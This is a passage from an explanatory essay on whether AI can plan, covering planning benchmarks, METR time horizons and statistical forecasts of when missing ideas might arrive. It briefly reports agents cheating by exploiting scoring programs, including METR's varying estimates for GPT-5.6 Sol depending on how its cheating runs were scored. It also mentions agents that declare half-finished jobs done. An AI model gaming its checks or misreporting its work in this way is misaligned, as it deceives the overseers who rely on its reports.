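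Lawsen's other main objection was about the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 6,400 moves. Twelve disks take 4,095 moves and thirteen take 8,191, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not have written out the thirteen-disk solution however well it planned. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit would not explain a failure at that size. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that models cut their answers short well before the limit. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

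The program shows that the models knew the method, but it is weak evidence that they could have worked it out themselves, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Supplying the method did not help, which is probably the most informative result. A model that fails at the same puzzle size with and without the method is having trouble carrying it out, which Sinha and colleagues would call a failure of execution. The River Crossing failures are therefore better evidence about planning than the Tower of Hanoi failures.

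Long answers soon became less of an obstacle. GPT-5, released two months after Apple's paper, wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator to take passengers to their floors.

### Catching up with the classical planners

That plan comes from the test by Corrêa and colleagues, who took all the precautions described above. They used 45 tasks in each domain, with sizes drawn from the same ranges as the 2023 International Planning Competition. The block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the standard PlanBench set, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. Each LLM had one attempt per task. Its prompt included two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes.

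The improvement is recent. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. When random strings replaced the names, the three models solved 0, 0 and 152. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning probably explains the jump. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved 11 more tasks than the best planner with the original names, and three fewer with random strings.

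The totals hide large differences between domains. The planner column in the table gives the best result from the three planners that took part (LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu).

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Best planner | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: restack blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches | 31 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
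| Floortile: paint a pattern with robots | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: run an elevator | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: collect samples and images on a planet | 34 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times. In the other six domains together, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini 156. In Rovers, which requires coordinating several vehicles, Gemini solved fewer than half as many as LAMA. Running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253, eight more than Gemini. Gemini's overall lead of 11 tasks could also be luck, since the difference between two such totals has a standard error of about 11 tasks if the results are treated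 as independent. It is fair to describe Gemini as level with the best planners, but not as better than them.

Even when random strings replaced the names, Gemini's visible reasoning showed that it often worked out the domain from the structure of the rules. For instance, a grid where an agent can push objects but not pull them is recognisable as Sokoban whatever the names are. Gemini regularly recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never recognised the other four domains. Its score fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success had depended on recognition, the score should have fallen far more in the second group. This is good evidence that Gemini can plan from unfamiliar rules, at least when somebody has written them down completely. Weaker models relied more on the names. With random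 strings, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, solved 41% fewer tasks and GPT-5 26% fewer, compared with only 6% fewer for Gemini.

Gemini used more computation when the names were missing, and on some tasks it reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. Even with the names, LLMs need far more computing resources than classical planners to solve such tasks. The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically took seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory just to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that LLMs use orders of magnitude more energy.

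The tests did not cover the search for shortest plans, or tasks in which actions take time or use up measured quantities such as fuel. When a classical planner fails, it returns no plan, but an LLM may return a plan that doesn't work. A checking program detects such plans at once in PDDL tasks, but often nobody has such a program for a holiday or a company's budget.

### Holidays, shopping and a simulated company

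Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba built *DeepPlanning*, a benchmark of tasks that resemble ordinary errands but that a program can still check. They asked agents to plan trips of two to seven days, minute by minute and with a full budget, and to fill a shopping cart as cheaply as the requirements and coupons allowed. The agents had to use the tools provided to look up trains, opening hours, prices and stock. They could discover some obstacles, such as a museum closed on the planned day, only by looking them up.

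The best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, got 44.6% of the tasks completely right. It produced a faultless itinerary for 35.0% of the trips and the correct cart for 54.2% of the shopping tasks. Without reasoning, the same model produced a faultless itinerary for 0.4% of the trips.

Although only 35% of its itineraries were faultless, they passed an average of 88.5% of eight feasibility categories, each of which counts only if the plan passes every check in it. They also met all of the user's personal wishes in 83.3% of cases. If the categories and the wishes were independent, the share of faultless plans would be 0.885⁸ × 0.833, or 31%, which is close to the actual result. Adding conditions that a plan must meet lowers its chance of success in the same way as adding steps, because the probabilities multiply.

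Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common errors were in fitting the parts of a plan together, such as scheduling two activities at the same time or choosing a combination of coupons that missed the lowest price. Sometimes the agent had the right information but ignored it, as when it booked four people on a flight with two seats left. Classical planners are designed to avoid this kind of error, but they would first need a formal description of the whole trip.

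A holiday plan can be checked before anyone leaves, but running a business also requires acting on incomplete information and dealing with the consequences. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) put 12 models in charge of a simulated company for a simulated year, three times each. The company starts with $200,000 and eight employees. The agent chooses contracts, assigns staff and decides when to move the clock forward. With about a third of the clients, the work at least triples once the agent accepts a contract, and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its own record of failures. It sees just the last 20 turns of its history, so it has to write notes to remember anything older.

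Three models consistently ended above their starting capital. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 a little over $1 million. Two others made much smaller profits on average, and the remaining seven lost money. The three leaders inspected contracts more often than most models and kept notes on bad clients.

A model can write a good plan and then not follow it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for whether its staff could meet a deadline, and a rule to take one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting any of them. It went bankrupt in two of its three runs. The prompt may have contributed, because it included advice to run several tasks at once "when possible".

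Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did best on the PDDL tasks, went bankrupt in two of its three runs of the simulated company and wrote almost no notes. Three runs are too few to rank models precisely, but this result is a reason not to infer skill at one kind of planning from skill at the other. A PDDL task gives a model every rule and fact at the start, while the most valuable fact in the simulated company is hidden. A model that doesn't look for that fact and write it down will keep losing money, however well it can search through possible plans.

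### Repeated attempts and the software around the model

A system that plans reliably has to succeed repeatedly. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and ran each task three times. ("Pass@1" is the success rate on a single attempt.) The average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more. The success rates of the strongest models fell less. DeepSeek V3's, for example, fell from 92.9% to 79.8%.

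Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than a constant risk of failure would predict. Their calculation assumes that medium tasks involve twice as many steps as short ones and long tasks four times as many. If task length is measured in human time instead, success falls more slowly than a constant risk would predict. A two-hour task is at least 24 times as long as a five-minute one, so at a constant risk per minute DeepSeek V3's success rate should have dropped to 17% or less. The two results differ probably because human time is a poor guide to how much work an agent does. In this benchmark, a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight uses of a tool, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. As tasks got longer, scores for partial completion fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but hardly changed in document processing.

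The study also cites an earlier result on customer-service tasks for a shop. GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt, but succeeded on all of eight attempts only 25% of the time. If each attempt had had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o could do some of the tasks reliably and others hardly at all, which the average doesn't show. Such an agent is more useful than 61% suggests to someone who can choose its tasks, but for someone who can't, trying again will often not help.

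Khanal and colleagues gave ten models a notepad, and on long tasks it made no difference or made results worse for all of them, whereas notes had helped in the simulated company. The two findings are compatible because the agents in YC-Bench lost their older history and had only their notes to rely on. The agents with the notepad could still see their history, so writing notes mostly used up steps. When YC-Bench kept 30 turns of history instead of 20, GPT-5.4 Mini ended the year with more than twice as much money, but the larger GPT-5.4 completed far fewer contracts.

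### Which kinds of planning have arrived

Under the definition that compares AI with classical planners, AI that can plan exists if systems are judged by the total number of tasks they solve, the tasks use meaningful names, and any valid plan counts.

Whether current systems can plan long tasks reliably depends on the type of work and the success rate required. MiniMax M2.5, one of the open-weight models that Khanal and colleagues tested, just passed an 80% threshold on tasks of two hours or more, scoring 82.8% with a margin of error of nearly eight points. GPT-5.2 scored far below 80% on trips and shopping, though developers have released stronger models since, so its scores are a lower bound on what AI can do now. No model in either study came close to 99%. METR's time horizons more directly measure when models reach a given success rate on long tasks.

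None of these tests puts a system in the kind of unfamiliar world LeCun has in mind. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models every rule in writing, and He and colleagues explained most of their rules but left the agents to find out which clients to avoid. A robot doing chores in an unfamiliar house gets no such rules, and it may have to plan at several levels of detail.

No one has tested whether any of these models plans using an understanding of its own situation. The agents in YC-Bench pursued profit because they were prompted to.

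## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI completes

Tests such as PlanBench and YC-Bench measure what models can do at one moment. To predict when models will reach a given level, a forecaster needs results for many models over several years, all on the same scale. METR's time horizons are the best-known series of this kind. A forecaster can pick a task length, such as a month of work, and calculate when the trend would reach it.

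### How METR measures a horizon

To time its tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, METR records two hours. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

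An AI agent then attempts each task six times and a program scores the results. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this step as a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of task length. In symbols:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the success rate is 1/2), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The success rate is 80% when (t/h)^β = 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour.

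A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across four-hour tasks, and its chance on each one can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which were close to its horizon as METR then measured it, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

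### From three minutes to sixteen hours

METR (2026) published the first five values in this table in January, after enlarging its set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
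| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had modestly raised the values for recent models, so the January figures may be slightly high. The value for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May, is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

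The measured speed of the trend depends on the starting year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled every 196 days. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizons at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

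The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's January revision increased the set from 170 tasks to 228, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

Some doublings may also be easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose almost linearly outside that range. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 could therefore be much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold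 increases. The leading models of 2024 still had horizons within the easier range, so the 89-day doubling time may be too short.

A rough check is to consider only horizons above 30 minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew from 60 minutes to 320 in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months on average. Two models with wide confidence intervals are weak evidence, but they suggest that the easy stretch does not explain all of the speed-up from the earlier seven-month doubling time.

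METR has since extended its measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The new tests include far longer tasks than the old ones and some more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

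### Do long tasks measure planning?

Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with LeCun, called METR's tasks "planning tasks" in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He said the best models were furthest behind people in planning, especially over long tasks, but that AI would reach human level in five years if the seven-month doubling trend continued. He added that METR had tested only one family of tasks.

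Bengio did not say what length of task counts as human level. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it would double 8.6 times in five years, growing from one hour in early 2025 to about 380 hours, or a little over two working months, by early 2030. If it doubles every four months, it would reach that length in 34 months, at about the end of 2027. These are 50% horizons, so an agent at human level by this measure would still fail at half of the two-month projects.

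There are good reasons to connect long tasks with planning. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to be able to do single steps but to struggle to string many together. METR also doesn't count a task as long just because it contains many separate pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the agent has to choose its next step based on what it has already tried.

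But horizons can also grow for other reasons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with improvements in reasoning and tool use. Knowledge also helps. METR notes that agents need to look up fewer things than people do. Suppose a programmer spends 80 minutes of a two-hour task reading about an unfamiliar software library and 40 minutes deciding what to write and writing it. A model that learned the library in training has to do only the 40-minute part, but METR credits it with a two-hour task.

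An AI's horizon also depends on persistence, meaning whether the system keeps information between steps. Chen and colleagues distinguish persistence, the number of steps a task needs, and the amount of text a model can take in at once. They describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, drift from the goal or declare a half-finished job done. Such an agent may have started with a good plan, and a better memory would lengthen its horizon even if it planned no better.

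Researchers could separate these causes by running the same long tasks twice, once with only the goal and once with an expert's plan in the prompt. If the plan greatly lengthened an agent's horizon, poor planning had been holding it back. If it made little difference, the agent's trouble was in carrying out the plan, as it probably was in Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests. Without this comparison, a rising horizon is good evidence that agents plan well enough for more of METR's tasks, but researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from planning.

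### When an agent might complete a month of work

Suppose a forecaster defines arrival as completing METR-style tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, at a success rate of 80%. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, or 3.1 hours, in May 2026. The number of doublings still needed is

log₂(167 / 3.1) = 5.75,

and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the wait. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a success rate of 99%. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the 99% horizon is about 1/22 of the 80% horizon, so reaching the same length takes another 4.5 doublings.

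| Doubling time | A month of work at 80% | A month of work at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | October 2027 | November 2028 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | October 2029 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | April 2032 |

These dates illustrate what each trend implies. They depend less on the starting point than on the doubling time. For example, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about four hours, which would bring the April 2028 date forward by only six weeks.

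The dates for 99% are probably too early, because the results for Mythos Preview do not fit a constant risk of failure. If the risk were constant, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or more than five hours. Its measured 80% horizon is 3.1 hours, which is at most 0.19 times the 50% horizon, or 0.25 times using Naam's figure. Mythos Preview therefore fails more often on fairly short tasks than we would expect from its 50% horizon. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as they did for GPT-5.

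A METR logistic curve that passes through 50% success on 16-hour tasks and 80% on 3.1-hour tasks has a slope (β) of 0.84 and puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the same 80% horizon would imply a 99% horizon of about eight minutes. The logistic estimate is about half as long, so it delays each forecast date for 99% reliability by about one doubling time. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could change the result.

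### How the extrapolation can go wrong

METR does not trust its measurements beyond 16 hours, and a working month is ten times that long. In the January set, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Few tasks were still too hard for the best models, so a handful of results could greatly change a model's estimated time horizon.

In the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times could affect the results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. At a doubling time of four months, that would move a forecast by about five months. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks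 alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which no one can check from the public data.

Cheating has a larger effect on the estimates. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest and lowest figures differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. An agent that exploits the scoring program to get a task marked as complete has not shown that it could do the work, so forecasters of planning ability should prefer a rule that gives no credit for cheating.

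Real work is also messier than METR's self-contained tasks. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program ran tests. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

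The gap may not close as fast as horizons grow. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and maths, and is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful.

Naam compared the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI. He estimates that agents doing real work inside the companies succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates for the same period are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

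Part of this gap exists because METR defines a task's length by how long it takes contractors who are new to the project, and an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Naam's benchmark figure is also uncertain, because he converts it from a general index of AI capability instead of using measured time horizons. Still, a company that wants to hand over its own work should start from a figure closer to 16 minutes than to three hours. From 16 minutes in October 2026, a month of work is 9.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, AI would reach it in November 2029 instead of April 2028. However, Naam argues that OpenAI's internal figure has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend.

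### Reasons to expect slower progress

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because of the cost of computing power. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of the cost of training, so developers could expand it many times over without greatly raising the total. Suppose a developer spends $100 million training a model, including $1 million on reinforcement learning. Raising that part tenfold adds $9 million, a second tenfold increase adds $90 million, and a third adds $900 million. If each tenfold increase lengthens horizons by about the same factor, the developer soon has to pay far more for the same improvement or accept slower progress.

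METR's data show no slowdown so far, but they can't rule one out. METR found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It did not use an S-shaped curve, which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, because small changes in the early data would lead to very different predictions of where it levels off. Both optimists and Ord would expect a steady trend before any slowdown.

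Developers can also offset rising costs by finding methods that need less computing power. Whether they find enough depends partly on how much AI speeds up their research.

### Reasons to expect faster progress

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and published the results on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, though this figure came from informal polls and interviews.

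If the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two, and AI would reach month-long tasks in spring 2027 instead of April 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. But he notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

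Outsiders can't check all of the evidence, because Anthropic had parts of METR's report redacted, including the analysis of bottlenecks. *Iron Makes Iron*, an article by an OpenAI employee in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes METR's finding as applying to "well-specified tasks", so the finding may not extend to work that needs judgment. The article also reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

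METR, by contrast, is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. Both findings could be right, since a company also spends money on experiments, staff and running AI systems that assist the staff. If this spending drives the acceleration, Ord's argument applies to it too, because budgets can't keep growing faster than revenue and investment for long.

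A forecaster can allow for either possibility by letting the doubling time change. Suppose the doubling time is four months in May 2026 and each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before. The forecast date for a month of work at 80% then moves from April 2028 to October 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time, the date is November 2027. Over six doublings, this change affects the date less than the choice between a doubling time of four months and one of seven. Over longer periods, the effect is much larger. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 40 months, so the formula predicts that agents will complete tasks of any length by September 2029.

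## Estimating the wait for an idea that is still missing

Extending a trend makes sense only if the methods behind it keep working. Some researchers, including LeCun, think that current methods will never produce a machine that can plan its way through the chores in an unfamiliar house, and that a new idea is needed first. A forecaster who agrees can't plot progress towards that idea, but can still put probabilities on dates by treating the breakthrough as an event with some chance of happening each year.

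### The same chance every year

The simplest model keeps the arrival rate constant. If the breakthrough has a chance r of arriving in any year, the probability that it is still missing after t years is (1 − r)^t. With m as the median wait, this equals 2^(−t/m), the same formula that Ord used for an agent's chance of getting through a task without failing. The date by which the idea has arrived with probability q is then

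t = m × log₂(1 / (1 − q)).

For q = 10% this gives 0.152m, and for q = 90% it gives 3.32m. Suppose the median is 10 years, which means a chance of 6.7% per year. The 10th percentile is then 1.5 years and the 90th is 33 years. The 90th percentile is about 22 times the 10th, whatever the median is.

Chance alone produces this spread. Even if every expert correctly agreed on a rate of 6.7% per year, their best forecast in late 2026 would still be "probably between 2028 and 2060". Disagreement about the rate widens the range further.

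The model is also memoryless. If five years pass without the idea, the median remaining wait is still 10 years, because the model assumes that no progress accumulates in the meantime. Repeatedly saying that a breakthrough is ten years off is therefore consistent with this model, though it may look evasive.

The formula also assumes that someone will eventually find the idea. If there is a 20% chance that no such idea exists, the median wait rises from 10 years to 14, and there is no 90th percentile because the chance of ever finding the idea is only 80%.

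### When more than one idea is missing

Forecasters sometimes estimate the wait by listing what AI still lacks. In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser gave the example of someone who reasons that AI able to do most human jobs needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to combine logic with statistical learning, and guesses that such AI is at least 20 years away. He wrote that he had not seen anyone use much more than their gut for such estimates, and that he reasoned this way himself.

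The arithmetic can at least show how long a wait a list of missing ideas implies. The figures in the table are all illustrative and assume that each idea on its own has a median wait of five years.

| Missing ideas | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8 years | 5 years | 17 years |
| Three, any one of which is enough | 0.3 years | 1.7 years | 5.5 years |
| Three, all necessary, pursued in parallel | 4.5 years | 11 years | 24 years |
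| Three, all necessary, found one after another | 8 years | 19 years | 38 years |

If researchers pursue all three ideas in parallel, the probability that they have found all of them after t years is (1 − 2^(−t/5))³, which reaches one half at about 11 years. If they can start on each idea only after finding the one before, the median wait is 19 years. That is more than three times the 5-year median for one idea, because medians don't add the way averages do. A few very long waits raise the average for one idea to 7.2 years, so the average for three is 21.6 years, a little above the median.

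A very early arrival is much less likely if several ideas are needed. A single idea with a five-year median wait has a 13% chance of arriving in the first year. If three such ideas must be found one after another, the chance of finding all three in the first year is 0.04%. The range of total waits is also narrower in relative terms, with the 90th percentile only about five times the 10th, because a short wait for one idea often offsets a long wait for another.

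The wait can depend as much on whether the missing ideas can be developed in parallel as on how hard each one is. A robot's designers could work on better memory and hierarchical planning at the same time. But if hierarchical planning needs a world model, nobody can test it properly until someone has built a good enough one.

### Why one arrival settles little

Suppose one forecaster expected a median wait of 5 years and another a median of 20, and the idea arrives in the third year. The chance of arrival in that year was 2^(−2/5) − 2^(−3/5), or 9.8%, under the 5-year median and 3.2% under the 20-year median. The evidence therefore favours the first forecaster by only about 3 to 1. An observer who had found the two equally credible should now give a 75% chance that the first forecaster's estimate was the better one.

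The forecaster with the 20-year median gave the idea a 10% chance of arriving within three years, so an arrival that early would not prove the forecast wrong. Even an arrival on the first day would favour the 5-year median over the 20-year one by at most 4 to 1.

Evidence against the optimist builds up just as slowly while the idea is missing. After 10 years without it, the evidence favours the 20-year median over the optimist's by 2.8 to 1, and after 20 years by 8 to 1. People who disagree about a single breakthrough could easily wait decades to find out whose rate was better. They would learn faster by forecasting many smaller advances, as long as they used the same reasoning for all the forecasts.

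### A rate from nothing but the waiting time

So far the rate has been an assumption. The simplest way to estimate it uses only the fact that the breakthrough hasn't happened yet. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n trials that all failed.

It is hard to decide what counts as a trial, and the choice changes the estimate. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance that the next decade will also have no earthquake. The other treats the same decade as ten yearly trials and gets 52%.

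Sevilla and Erdil cut time into ever smaller pieces until the choice no longer matters. After T years without success, the chance of none in the next t years is then

T / (T + t).

The formula follows from the constant-rate model when the rate, λ, is unknown. Given λ, the chance of no success in t years is e^(−λt). After T years without success, the rule in effect weights each possible rate by T × e^(−λT), so high rates, which would probably have produced a success by now, get little weight. Averaging e^(−λt) over these weights gives T/(T + t).

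Under this rule, the median further wait equals T, the time already spent waiting. The 10th percentile is T/9 and the 90th is 9T, which is 81 times as long. When the rate is known, the ratio between these percentiles is 22.

The estimate depends heavily on the year from which the wait is counted. For planning, one candidate is 1971, when the Stanford Research Institute introduced STRIPS. By 2026 the idea has then been missing for 55 years, so the median remaining wait is another 55 years, and the chance of the idea arriving within ten years is 15%. Another candidate is 2019, when MuZero planned with a world model it had learned. The wait so far is then seven years, the median remaining wait is seven more, and the chance of arrival within ten years is 59%.

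There is a reasonable case for the later date, because years of failure are informative only if success was possible, and no computer in 1971 could have learned a world model from a million hours of video, however clever the idea. But Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule is too optimistic when the observation period is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. For example, the rule would give a month-old building even odds of being gone within another month. The 59% has the same fault, because it leaves out what people know about how long hard research problems take.

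### Adding what is known about hard problems

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to include that knowledge in an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Laplace's rule with yearly trials would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, which is absurd for an ambitious project.

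Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1/N, chosen by looking at comparable projects. In the version he mostly used, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(N + n) after n years of failure. The chance of success within the next t years is then

t / (N + n + t − 1).

Davidson counted 64 years of failure from 1956, when the field of AI began, to 2020. With N = 300, the chance of AGI in the 16 years to 2036 was 16/379, or 4%. With N = 2, which is Laplace's original rule, it was 20%.

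To choose N, Davidson looked at four kinds of precedent. He listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, which had taken a median of 75 years. After allowing for the failures that a list of successes leaves out, he derived a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested less than 1/130. The number of transformative technologies that researchers are trying to build at any one time suggested less than 1/100, since otherwise several should arrive every decade. Mathematical conjectures suggested about 1/170. He called all these arguments weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100.

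A missing idea in planning should be easier to find than AGI is to achieve. Davidson gives human-level planning as one example of the many things AGI might require. A forecaster might therefore use the top of Davidson's range or a higher value. As an illustration, the table applies his formula to the two start dates.

| First-year chance | Arrival by 2036, clock starts in 1971 | Arrival by 2036, clock starts in 2019 |
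|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule in its time-based form | 15% | 59% |
| 1/50 | 9% | 15% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 3% |

The start date now matters much less, because somebody who expected a long wait from the beginning learns little from a few decades of failure. Most of the disagreement is then about the first-year chance, for which there is little evidence. Davidson's method also deliberately leaves out how close current systems seem to be, which many forecasters would consider the most important evidence.

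### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics has the best data of Davidson's precedents, though he thought it the least relevant. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* reports on a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. The analysis allowed for conjectures that were still open. The share that remained open fell exponentially with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, or about 6% per decade.

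The close fit gives the constant-rate model some support, because that model predicts an exponential curve, but the support is weaker than it looks. A mixture of easy and hard problems should produce a falling rate, because the easy ones are solved first, so a constant rate for the whole list might hide a rising chance of solving each conjecture. Bergal also warns that the list is not a fair sample. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because somebody solved it, while problems that stay unsolved for a long time become famous for that reason.

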